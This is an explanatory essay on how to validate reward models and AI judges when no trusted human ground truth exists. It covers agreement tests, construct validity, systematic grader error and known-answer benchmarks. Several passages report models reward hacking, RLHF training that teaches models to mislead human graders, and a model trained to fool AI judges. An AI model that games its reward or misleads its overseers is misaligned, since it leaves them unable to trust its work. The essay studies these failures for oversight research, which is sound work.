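# Validating reward signals for tasks where no trusted human ground truth exists

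## What it means to validate a reward signal, and when ground truth is missing

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This score is the reward signal, whatever produces it. For some tasks, a program can compute the score by comparing an answer with an answer key or running code against tests. No such program exists for an essay or a literature review, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the quality they want. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the scores of learned reward models and AI judges as proxies.

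Validating a reward signal means finding out whether it tracks the quality developers want. Ideally, they would compare its scores with the ground truth, meaning the correct grade for each output, even if nobody knows it. They usually compare the scores with human grades instead, which works as long as the graders can tell good outputs from bad ones.

### How developers build the signal

A reward model is a language model trained to give a single number to an output. Its training data are mostly pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person (or sometimes another model) has marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *RewardBench 2*, the standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that answer A beats answer B:

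$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here r is the score. Equal scores give an answer a 50% chance of being chosen over the other, and a 2-point lead gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the model to score the chosen answers in the data above the rejected ones. The formula doesn't include correctness, so the model learns whatever separates chosen answers from rejected ones, including confident prose if graders tend to choose it.

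An AI judge takes less work. The developer writes grading instructions for a general-purpose language model and gives it the outputs to grade. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reproduces a well-known prompt of this kind, which tells the model to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth and to ignore the length of the answers and the order in which they appear. Many judges also work from a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular question. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, use this rule to turn a rubric into a reward:

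$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, J_k}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

The judge gives each criterion a mark J of 0, 0.5 or 1, and w is the criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. For example, if a rubric has two merits, weighted 3 and 1, and one fault, weighted −1, a report that fully earns the first merit, half earns the second and commits the fault scores (3 + 0.5 − 1) / 4, or about 0.63.

### Validation by agreement

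*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for validating an LLM judge. Several people grade each item in a test set, and the evaluators merge these grades into one gold label per item, which they treat as ground truth. The judge grades the same items, and the evaluators accept it if it agrees with the gold labels often enough. The human grades should be held out, meaning that nobody used them to train or tune the judge.

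*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used agreement with human-reviewed labels to choose both a judge and a grading scale. The judge had to decide whether research reports covered particular points. The team tested three language models on 3,695 such decisions from 12 reports and measured agreement by macro-F1, which gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement. They chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.893, over DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.865) and Qwen 3.8 Max (0.840). Adding a third verdict for partly covered points lowered Gemini's score to 0.806, so the team returned to two.

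A model is often accepted as a judge if it agrees with people as closely as they agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average (1 would be perfect). GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, so the study accepted it as a judge. The exception was soundness, on which the experts agreed least with one another and the model agreed with them even less. This is a concern because soundness is the dimension closest to whether an idea is right.

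Some studies use the same human grades to tune a judge and to test it. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), three experts scored 120 reports, and the researchers then rewrote the judge's prompts until its scores came close to the experts' averages on those reports. That match is weak evidence that the judge would agree with experts on new reports. The researchers later had experts rank further reports on the same 120 queries.

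### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. At first they called a test valid if it correlated with the outcome it was meant to predict, but some attributes have no single outcome to correlate with. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces construct validity to Cronbach and Meehl, who introduced it for these cases in 1955. A construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the scores as measures of it. Validity therefore belongs to an interpretation of the scores, so the same judge might be a valid measure of readability but a poor measure of truth.

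Agreement with human graders is only part of the evidence that a reward signal is valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several components of construct validity, including whether a measure correlates with other measures of the same construct, whether it captures all the relevant aspects of that construct, and whether it predicts what it ought to predict. A judge can agree closely with human graders and still leave out a relevant aspect if the graders leave it out too.

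In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges more directly by asking them whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits changed only a claim's wording, so a valid judge should have kept its verdict. Others changed the substance, for instance by extending a result from one basin to all basins, so the verdict should have changed. Human annotators determined which edits were which. Across seven judges, compared at similar levels of stability, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed for only 31.9% of the substantive ones, a failure that testing stability alone would have missed.

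The same team found that simple predictors that used only surface form reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public test sets, including about two thirds of the human votes in MT-Bench, a popular chat benchmark. This is a reason to distrust high agreement, because a judge could achieve much of it on such a set without assessing quality.

Whether a signal measures the right thing, called its construct validity, is a separate question from whether it keeps doing so under optimization. Training searches for outputs that score highly, and some outputs score highly without doing what the signal was meant to reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Shao and colleagues give the example of a model that copies its sources word for word to raise its citation score. Malik and colleagues found that the reward model with the best benchmark score need not produce the best model after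 training, partly because a reward model works better when it descends from the same base model as the model being trained. Construct validity comes before any training against the signal and is the more basic question, because a judge that cannot tell a sound report from an unsound one has no accuracy to lose under optimization.

### Three ways to lack ground truth

Sometimes a correct grade exists but the available judges cannot work it out. For example, a reader with no training in genetics could not correctly grade a report on whether a patient's mutation makes them eligible for a certain therapy. A specialist might do better, but there may be no specialist who can grade the hardest outputs correctly.

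In other cases no single correct grade exists. Guerdan and colleagues use toxicity as their main example, because whether a comment counts as toxic can depend on its cultural setting. Careful people disagree about it, and more expertise won't resolve the disagreement. Forcing each grader to pick one option and then taking the majority hides this disagreement and also affects which judge looks best. In their study of online comments, the judge that the usual procedure selected performed as much as 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several acceptable ratings.

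The third possibility is that the answer arrives late. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, cite this as a case where expert judgment stayed wrong until the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have agreed on the wrong grade for a paper on the aether. Waiting would have fixed the grade, but waiting is not always safe. Bowkis and colleagues worry about assessments of whether a new AI system is safe to deploy, because a mistake might be corrected only after the system has caused harm.

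### Crisp and fuzzy tasks, easy and hard supervision

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, which they take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on what is correct. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree.

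Humans can supervise some fuzzy tasks well. Hardly anyone could write down the exact rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, yet people do it well, and their labels make good training data. Bowkis and colleagues therefore separate easy-to-supervise fuzzy tasks from hard-to-supervise ones, on which human judgment of the output is systematically flawed. Averaging more graders reduces random errors but not systematic ones, which recur on the same kind of output. A hundred graders who share a systematic error will give the wrong answer with great confidence, and a judge that matches them will appear highly accurate.

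A clear standard does not guarantee that people can apply it. A proof in ordinary prose is either valid or not, but a tired referee may miss a gap in a long one. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models produce mathematical proofs that are convincing but false.

Formal proof avoids most of this problem. The author writes both the theorem and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. Nobody has to read the proof to trust it, however long or strange it is. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally leaves out the condition that the two numbers be prime. The checker will accept a trivial proof of the wrong theorem. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and a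 competent person can read and check it. Most of the work that people now want from AI systems has no equivalent checker.

### An AI judge of research reports

Research reports are a good example of such work. A deep research agent is an AI system that searches the web or the scientific literature over many steps and writes up its findings in a long report with citations. People tend to ask for these reports on subjects they do not know well. They can see that a report is fluent and tidy, but it is much harder for them to notice that it omits the main dissenting study or cites a paper that does not support its claim. So developers have an AI judge grade the report against a rubric.

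These grades already serve as reward signals. Shao and colleagues trained their research agent on rubric scores from GPT-4.1-mini. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a dedicated rubric judge trained on the scores and explanations of a stronger AI model.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such a judge can be validated by comparison with human preferences, which the paper calls standard practice in the field. Its annotators, most of them computer scientists with doctorates, ranked reports on computer-science questions, spending 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three. Two annotators agreed on 55.0% of pairs, and the judge agreed with annotators on 51.6%. Both figures are better than they look, because ties were allowed and a tie against a win counted as disagreement. Still, the judge performs about as well as a person by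 a standard that is very low, since the annotators often disagreed with each other.

Some of the disagreement was a matter of taste, since one annotator cared most about citations and another about coverage. Expertise may also have mattered. The judge's overall score matched annotators' preferences on 65.0% of pairs when they worked near their own field, but on only 57.3% when they wrote the questions themselves, on topics they knew intimately. With 60 pairs in one group and 75 in the other, that gap could easily be chance. If it is real, the judge's preferences are closer to a well-informed outsider's than to a specialist's. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert reports, is consistent with this. Its AI judges came closest to specialists when they had task-specific guidance on cues that non-experts may overlook.

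A user who cannot assess the report cannot validate the judge that scores it either, and hiring specialists helps only if they can assess the report. Researchers have tried six other kinds of evidence, all of which bear on construct validity. They differ mainly in the source of the ground truth used for comparison.

| Kind of evidence | Where the truth comes from |
|---|---|
| Known-answer tasks | A record independent of the judge, such as an answer key or the result of a finished experiment |
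| Synthetic ground truth | The experimenter, who built the task, for example by planting an error in a sound report |
| Sandwiching | Experts, who check the result only after non-experts have finished supervising the model |
| Weak-to-strong experiments | True labels, which researchers withhold while a weaker model does the supervising |
| Consistency checks | Logic: certain outputs cannot all be correct together, whichever of them is wrong |
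| Agreement between judges | No outside source; the estimate rests on an assumption about how the judges' errors are related |

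## Why held-out human judgment can stop working as validation

When people often misjudge outputs, a reward signal can lose agreement with them by being right and gain it by making the same mistakes. The argument goes like this:

1. Agreement with people measures how closely a signal tracks human judgment, whether or not that judgment is correct.
2. On some tasks human judgment errs systematically, because the same kinds of output fool most people.
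3. When an output fools people, a correct grade counts as a disagreement and a copied mistake counts as an agreement. A signal that copies the mistakes can therefore beat one that tracks the truth.
4. Keeping some human grades out of training doesn't help, because the held-out grades contain the same mistakes.

### A worked example

Suppose human graders mark each of the 1,000 answers in a test set correct or incorrect. They grade 800 correctly. The other 200 are wrong but persuasive, and the graders accept them all. A developer has to choose between two reward signals, T and P.

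Signal T grades 95% of answers correctly, and its errors are independent of people's errors. Its grades match people's on about 760 of the 800 answers that people grade correctly. People misgrade the other 200 answers, which are persuasive but wrongly judged, so T's grades match theirs only on the roughly 10 that T also misgrades. In total, T's grades match people's on about 770 answers, or 77%.

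Signal P predicts human grades and matches them on 98% of the 1,000 answers. The 20 mismatches occur at the same rate in both groups, with 16 among the 800 answers people grade correctly and 4 among the 200 they grade incorrectly. P is therefore right about 784 of the first group and only 4 of the second, for a total of 788.

| Signal | Agreement with people | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| T | 77% | 95% |
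| P | 98% | 78.8% |

The developer sees only the agreement column, where P scores 21 points higher, and so chooses P. Training then uses a signal that accepts nearly every persuasive wrong answer.

Suppose the developer tunes the signals on half the answers and tests them on the other half. Each half contains about 100 of the persuasive wrong answers, so P scores about 98% on both. A held-out test is good at detecting a signal that has memorised its training examples, but not a mistake present in both halves. A larger test set would make the 98% more precise but no closer to 78.8%.

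Whether P or T is the better signal depends on how often people are wrong. If they err on a share e of the answers, P's true accuracy is 0.98 − 0.96e, while T's stays at 0.95. P is therefore better when people err on fewer than about 3% of answers, and T is better above that. At every error rate, though, P agrees with people more often than T does.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built a simple reward to imitate human graders who were checking computer programs. The graders mostly wrote a few simple tests, so the reward ran each program against only the two simplest of its tests, which numbered 34 on average. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, while true correctness, meaning that a program passed every test, correlated with them at 0.49. Human graders correlated with each other at 0.63. Under a rule that accepts any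 judge that agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another, the two-test reward would nearly pass and a perfect judge would clearly fail.

Recorded labels can also understate a better judge's lead. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a judge called JEV with GPT-6 on standard test sets, and a human annotator then settled items they disagreed on. On two tasks, the benchmark's labels had understated GPT-6's lead by 1.7 and 3.3 points.

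Held-out accuracy can also miss damage to the labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and people did not notice 91% of the swaps. Wu then corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal, but standard accuracy barely changed. Accuracy depends only on which of two answers gets the higher score, so the gap between the scores can shrink a great deal before accuracy drops.

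### Correcting for random human error

If human mistakes are random, there is a way to correct for them. Suppose people are wrong on a known share e of items, and their mistakes are independent of the signal's. The signal agrees with people when both are right or both are wrong. If its true accuracy is A, then:

$$\text{agreement} = A(1-e) + (1-A)e$$

Rearranging this gives the accuracy:

$$A = \frac{\text{agreement} - e}{1 - 2e}$$

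In the example, e is 0.2. For T, the formula gives (0.77 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 95%, which is correct. For P, it gives (0.98 − 0.2) / 0.6, an impossible 130%. The formula fails for P because P's mistakes aren't independent of people's. If they were, even a perfect signal would agree with people only 80% of the time, so agreement well above 80% is a sign of shared errors.

The warning doesn't always appear. Suppose a third signal is right about 680 of the 800 answers that people grade properly, and makes the same mistake as people on 100 of the 200 persuasive ones. It agrees with people on 780 answers and is also right about 780. The formula puts its accuracy at 97%, which is believable. That makes the signal look better than T, although its true accuracy is 17 points lower than T's.

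People may also accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones, and a single error rate can't represent this difference. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction that uses two rates, one for how often people accept correct answers and one for how often they accept incorrect ones. If both rates are known and they differ, the correction recovers the judge's own rates. But it still assumes that the judge's verdict is independent of the human's among correct answers, and also among incorrect ones. Persuasive writing breaks that assumption because a persuasive wrong answer is more likely than a clumsy one to fool both the human and the judge.

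The correction is more believable when the grading is simple. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers tasks where a reference answer is available, used a language model to label answers, and its labels matched human ones on 97.5% of 3,212 samples. The paper converts accuracy against the model's labels into accuracy against human labels using the same kind of algebra and a similar independence assumption. With so few mismatches, the adjustment is small, and a score of 95% against the model's labels becomes about 93% against human labels.

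Finding e is harder, because measuring how often people are wrong requires the right answers, which are missing here. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, without saying which ones. A commenter asked how anyone could check that share by experiment without a source of true answers. One reply was that more expert teams with more time can sometimes produce better answers, which give some indication of ordinary graders' error rate. The other was to raise the assumed share until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little. This sets the share by what the developer can work with, and the person who suggested it admitted that it isn't based on what is safe.

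Checking how well graders agree with each other won't reveal e either. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated with those of the three experts at between 0.43 and 0.61, and with those of the five crowdworkers at between 0.03 and 0.07. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, as were the experts', so carelessness doesn't explain the gap. A correction for random noise would show no problem with either panel, even though they were measuring different things.

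### When people disagree and nobody is wrong

The correction also assumes that each item has one right grade, which isn't true of ambiguous ratings such as toxicity. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish between honest differences in how people read a task, careless mistakes, and the effect of forcing someone to pick one option when two seem reasonable.

Suppose most people think a comment could reasonably be called either toxic or not toxic, but pick "toxic" when forced to choose. One AI judge also considers both labels reasonable but picks "not toxic". Another considers only "toxic" reasonable. The second judge scores higher on the usual agreement measure, even though the first shares the human view of the comment. Such differences can explain the 34% shortfall that Guerdan and colleagues found when they tested five commercial models as judges.

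Letting raters mark every option they find reasonable would fix much of this, but it wouldn't expose a mistake that nearly all of them make. The paper's mathematical model includes human error but assumes, for simplicity, that every rater has the same error rates. The 34% figure is therefore evidence about ambiguous ratings and provides little evidence about persuasive wrong answers.

### Training can make people worse at grading

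So far the outputs have stayed fixed, but training changes them and may change how often people misjudge them. Wen and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trains against a reward that imitates human approval.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The study tried two reward models for this task, one trained on human verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two chatbots. In the second task, the model wrote a program and was trained with the two-test reward.

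The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The people judging answers could read the passage and had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Human error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
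|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two-test reward | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, human approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness hardly improved. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so reduced effort doesn't explain the higher approval. But those programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. One program passed all the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Training on true correctness instead improved correctness, and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

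By these figures, a perfect judge of the programs would have agreed with the students 68.7% of the time before RLHF and only 54.3% afterwards, so the agreement test would have made the judge look as if it were getting worse.

However, the experiment has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model received only a short piece of each passage during training. In about 86–88% of cases, that piece didn't contain enough information to find the right answer. The reward models received none of the passage. Training therefore mostly couldn't teach the model to answer correctly, only to sound correct.

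Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, the Chatbot Arena version, with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. They didn't repeat the human study, and they changed several things at once. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The shortened passages therefore explain most of the lost accuracy, but perhaps not all of the original result.

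A second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, which is a weak defence of an experiment that their paper presented as standard practice. They also say that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. This is more reasonable, though the paper should have mentioned it.

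The question-answering results are therefore little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The programming results are stronger evidence. About a third of the prompts in that setting were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Results from all three settings still show that training a model against a badly flawed signal can make its mistakes harder to spot, even for people who took no part in the training. Chandna and colleagues also don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

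*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and that misleading language also increased. On political questions, for example, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%. The study measured the language itself, not whether it fooled anyone.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used AI judges in place of people and trained a model to satisfy three of them at once. The share of the model's wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, while its true accuracy didn't change. A fourth judge, held out of training, accepted even more of the wrong answers, 56% before training and 85% after. It failed as a held-out test because it shared the weaknesses that the model had learned to exploit in the other three.

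### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as AI systems take on harder work. They examine a plan in which AI agents would do alignment research and help assess whether the next model is safe, and humans would review the assessment. They argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

One reason held-out human judgment can stop working is that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors and reviewers catch 80 of them. If training removes nine tenths of the errors they catch and none of the others, 28 errors remain, of which reviewers catch only 8. The reports are better, but the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 80% to 29%, so any human error rate that developers measured before training is out of date.

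The post on systematic human errors describes a related danger in debates between AI systems. People might judge ordinary questions well, but trained debaters might steer them towards strange questions that they judge badly. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then be weak evidence that people judge debates reliably.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. In their example, an agent writes a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model taking the test may see the name and realize what the test is for. A human researcher probably wouldn't make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it, even though it's trivial to fix once someone notices. Reviewers may also have to check far more work in less time, and some of that work may rest on arguments no human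 can follow.

Most of this is a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors by current models are still relatively easy to catch. The point about optimization has the most experimental support, though the best-known experiment, by Wen and colleagues, is disputed.

Developers might try to avoid unreliable grades by training on an easier task, which Bowkis and colleagues call a training proxy, and hoping the skill carries over. For example, if the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, the training proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Those predictions are easy to grade because the results are already known.

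To check whether the skill carried over, someone has to grade the experiments that the agent designs. Nobody can do that reliably, which is why the developers wanted a training proxy. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent has only learned to predict flawed tests. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either learn enough about how skills generalise to predict whether a skill will carry over without measuring it, or find better ways to grade the real task.

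### Where human judgment still works

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A finished sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) takes this idea from complexity theory and uses it to motivate having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, one of several ways to help people grade work they couldn't grade alone. Checking is easier whenever an answer comes with short evidence that is enough to verify it. A literature review can't provide that for the claim that no trial has found harm. To check the claim, a reader has to search for such a trial, which is most of the work of writing the review.

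Reading someone else's answer first can mislead a grader, even one that could solve the problem itself. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports that one judge misjudged answers when it only scored what it saw, but accepted just 1.2% of the wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem, and there may not be one for hard-to-supervise tasks.

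Adding graders reduces random error. If each grader is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of eleven about 1%. With enough graders, the majority grade approaches the truth, and agreement with it becomes a good measure of accuracy again. But adding graders doesn't help with the 200 persuasive answers, because those fool every grader.

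Human grades can be useful without being very accurate. Under the correction formula, a signal's agreement with people rises with its true accuracy as long as people are right more than half the time and their errors are independent of the signal's. A developer who only wants to pick the better of two signals therefore doesn't need to know the human error rate, e. For example, if people are wrong 20% of the time, they agree with a 95% accurate signal on 77% of items and with a 90% accurate one on 74%.

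This is probably the best defence of ordinary validation, but it depends almost entirely on the reward signal's errors being independent of the human raters' errors. Reward models are a worrying case because they usually learn from human comparisons, mistakes included. General-purpose AI judges might share fewer of people's blind spots. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 fairly small AI judges with human raters on summaries of news articles. The two groups' quality estimates correlated at 0.37. The paper also measured how hard each case was to judge, based on how far ratings strayed from a statistical model's predictions, and on this measure the groups barely correlated (0.09). That's mildly encouraging for independence, but a rating can differ from the prediction without being wrong, so it isn't direct evidence about shared errors.

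Human grades sometimes contain too little information to validate a judge. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tested a way of judging research questions in astronomy, and its human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.17, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge's low agreement with such raters is very little evidence of whether the judge is good or bad.

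Human grades can even rank judges in the wrong order. In one of the question-answering settings of Wen and colleagues, people were wrong about 58.5% of the outputs after RLHF. With an error rate e that high, 1 − 2e is negative, so if the errors were independent, the judge that agreed with people more would be the less accurate one. Flaws in that experiment make the figure a poor guide to ordinary training, but it shows that someone has to check whether people grade better than chance on the outputs produced after training.

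Finally, later events often correct mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing has worked well in physics, because its hypotheses are easy to test, but think it works less well in psychology. It can work well for AI outputs when the result arrives soon and a mistake does little harm, as when a program crashes on its first day of use. It works badly for safety assessments, where the harm may come before the correction. Training also makes any delay more harmful, because a model may learn from thousands of bad grades before the first outcome is known.

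## Known-answer tasks: testing a judge where the answer is already on record

When people can't reliably grade the outputs a judge will be used on, a developer can test the judge on similar outputs whose correct grades are already on record. For example, to test a judge meant to grade reports on open medical questions, the developer collects reports on questions that medicine has since settled, has the judge grade them without seeing the answers, and counts its mistakes. If there are few, the developer infers that the judge will also make few on the open questions.

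The recorded answer must come from a source other than the judge. Specialists may have worked it out with far more time than an ordinary grader gets. Later events may have settled it, as when a clinical trial reports its results. Or researchers may have answered the question after the judge's training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues recommend this last source for experiments on automated research.

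Known-answer tasks fix the worst flaw of held-out human grades, which is that a persuasive wrong answer can fool the graders. The developer checks the judge's verdicts against recorded answers, so accepting a wrong answer counts against the judge even if every human grader would have accepted it too. But the developer needs the judge for tasks that have no known answers, and this design doesn't measure how well it does on those.

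### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a judge catches the flaw in every one of n flawed outputs. Its miss rate, meaning the share of flawed outputs it accepts, could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the true miss rate is m and the misses are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

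$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the judge misses none of 300 flawed items, the developer can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%. One miss in 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. The developer would need about 3,000 flawed outputs, with no misses, to show that a judge misses fewer than one flaw in a thousand.

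Only flawed outputs count towards n. If half of the 300 items are sound, the limit is 2%, not 1%. The sound items are still needed to measure false alarms, meaning sound outputs that the judge rejects, because a judge that rejects everything never misses a flaw.

The bound also assumes that the developer chose the judge before seeing the results. A judge with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 300 flawed outputs. If a developer tries twenty such judges whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is nearly two in three. Rewriting one judge's prompt until it passes has much the same effect. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping a fresh set of items for the final test.

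The test items must be a random sample of the outputs the judge will grade, and this is the hardest condition to meet. If a tenth of the flawed outputs in real use have a kind of flaw that never appears in the test, and the judge misses all of them, its real miss rate is at least 10%, whatever it scored on the test. Adding more items with the flaws already covered won't reveal this.

Known-answer items are rarely a random sample. Some questions have answers on record because they were easier to settle, and exam questions have tidy wording and a single right answer. A judge might also recognize a test's format and grade more carefully than usual.

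In a better procedure, the developer draws outputs at random from real use and has the judge grade them before the answers are known. The developer then pays specialists to find the answers or waits for events to reveal them. Some answers never become known, though. If the judge accepts 300 outputs and specialists later determine the answers for 240 of them without finding a flaw, the other 60 could all be flawed, which would be 20% of the outputs the judge accepted.

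### Right verdicts and actual errors

A correct verdict is weak evidence that a judge understood what was wrong. When half the items are flawed, guessing gets half the verdicts right, and a judge may reject a flawed proof merely because of its style. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the errors themselves on record. Recchia and colleagues explained in an earlier version of the paper that most studies of ways to help judges had checked only whether the verdict was right.

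Their collection contains long solutions to problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts checked the solutions and, for most of the flawed ones, recorded where the error was or what was wrong. The team then gave AI models two tasks: saying whether a solution was correct, and identifying the error in a flawed solution, which is much harder to do by luck.

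| Material | Best verdict score (F1) | Best rate of finding the recorded error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.937 | 80.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.799 | 69.1% |
| Mathematics | 0.872 | 87.4% |
| Arguments about computer programs | 0.970 | 76.8% |
| Surgery, graded sentence by sentence | 0.936 | 81.9% |

F1 equals 1 when every verdict is right, but it isn't a percentage, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. The ranking of the models is more informative. On the science problems, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of o3-mini and Claude Opus 4, but it found fewer of the actual errors. A developer who compared only the verdicts would have missed this difference.

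The hardest test used 294 arguments that correctly stated whether a computer program worked but gave a faulty explanation. The best model found the fault in 40.1% of them, compared with a human baseline of 26.4%. Recchia and colleagues concluded that models find flaws more easily in arguments that reach a wrong final answer. Such arguments are common in tests that record only final answers, so these tests probably overstate how well a judge would handle a research report that reaches a true conclusion by bad reasoning. The low human score is also a reason for caution about the test, because experts may disagree about what is wrong with a bad explanation.

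These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current judges may well do better. Two features of the test would matter for any judge. First, a Claude model decided whether each judge had found the same error as the expert. Comparing two descriptions of an error is easier than finding it, but one AI judge's score still depends on another's judgment. Second, people or models wrote some of the flaws deliberately, and these may differ from the flaws a trained model would produce. The medical errors, however, were all genuine mistakes by AI models.

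Solutions to the same question also tend to share difficulties, so they aren't independent. The 522 sentences in the law material come from 40 solutions to only ten questions, four per question. If a judge tends to get a whole question right or wrong, a perfect score on all the flawed sentences is closer to ten successes than to hundreds. With ten independent successes, the exact formula puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 26%. The team allowed for this clustering in its margins of error.

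### When the recorded answer is wrong

Wrong records, like wrong human grades, distort a test by penalizing a judge that gets those items right. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound on how often the judge disagrees with the records, rather than on how often it is wrong.

Recchia and colleagues had experts mark which items were unambiguous and ready to use. In science, 382 of 396 passed, but in medicine only 222 of 319 did, and in Lojban 120 of 192. Some of the items that failed may have had correct answers but unclear questions. Removing the failed items makes the recorded answers more trustworthy, but it also makes the test less like real work, where unclear questions are common.

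Doubts remain even about the items that passed. A single clinician who took the medical test scored 0.548 on verdicts and identified 34.4% of the recorded errors, far below the best model. The records reflect the views of several clinicians, and the score doesn't show whether this one missed a great deal or read some cases differently from the others.

In a more informative check on the science problems, the team showed the model o3 a correct solution beside each flawed one and asked it to describe the first error. Even with this help, o3's description matched the record only 78.5% of the time, so some apparent failures by the best unaided judge, which reached 69.1%, may be disagreements about which error came first.

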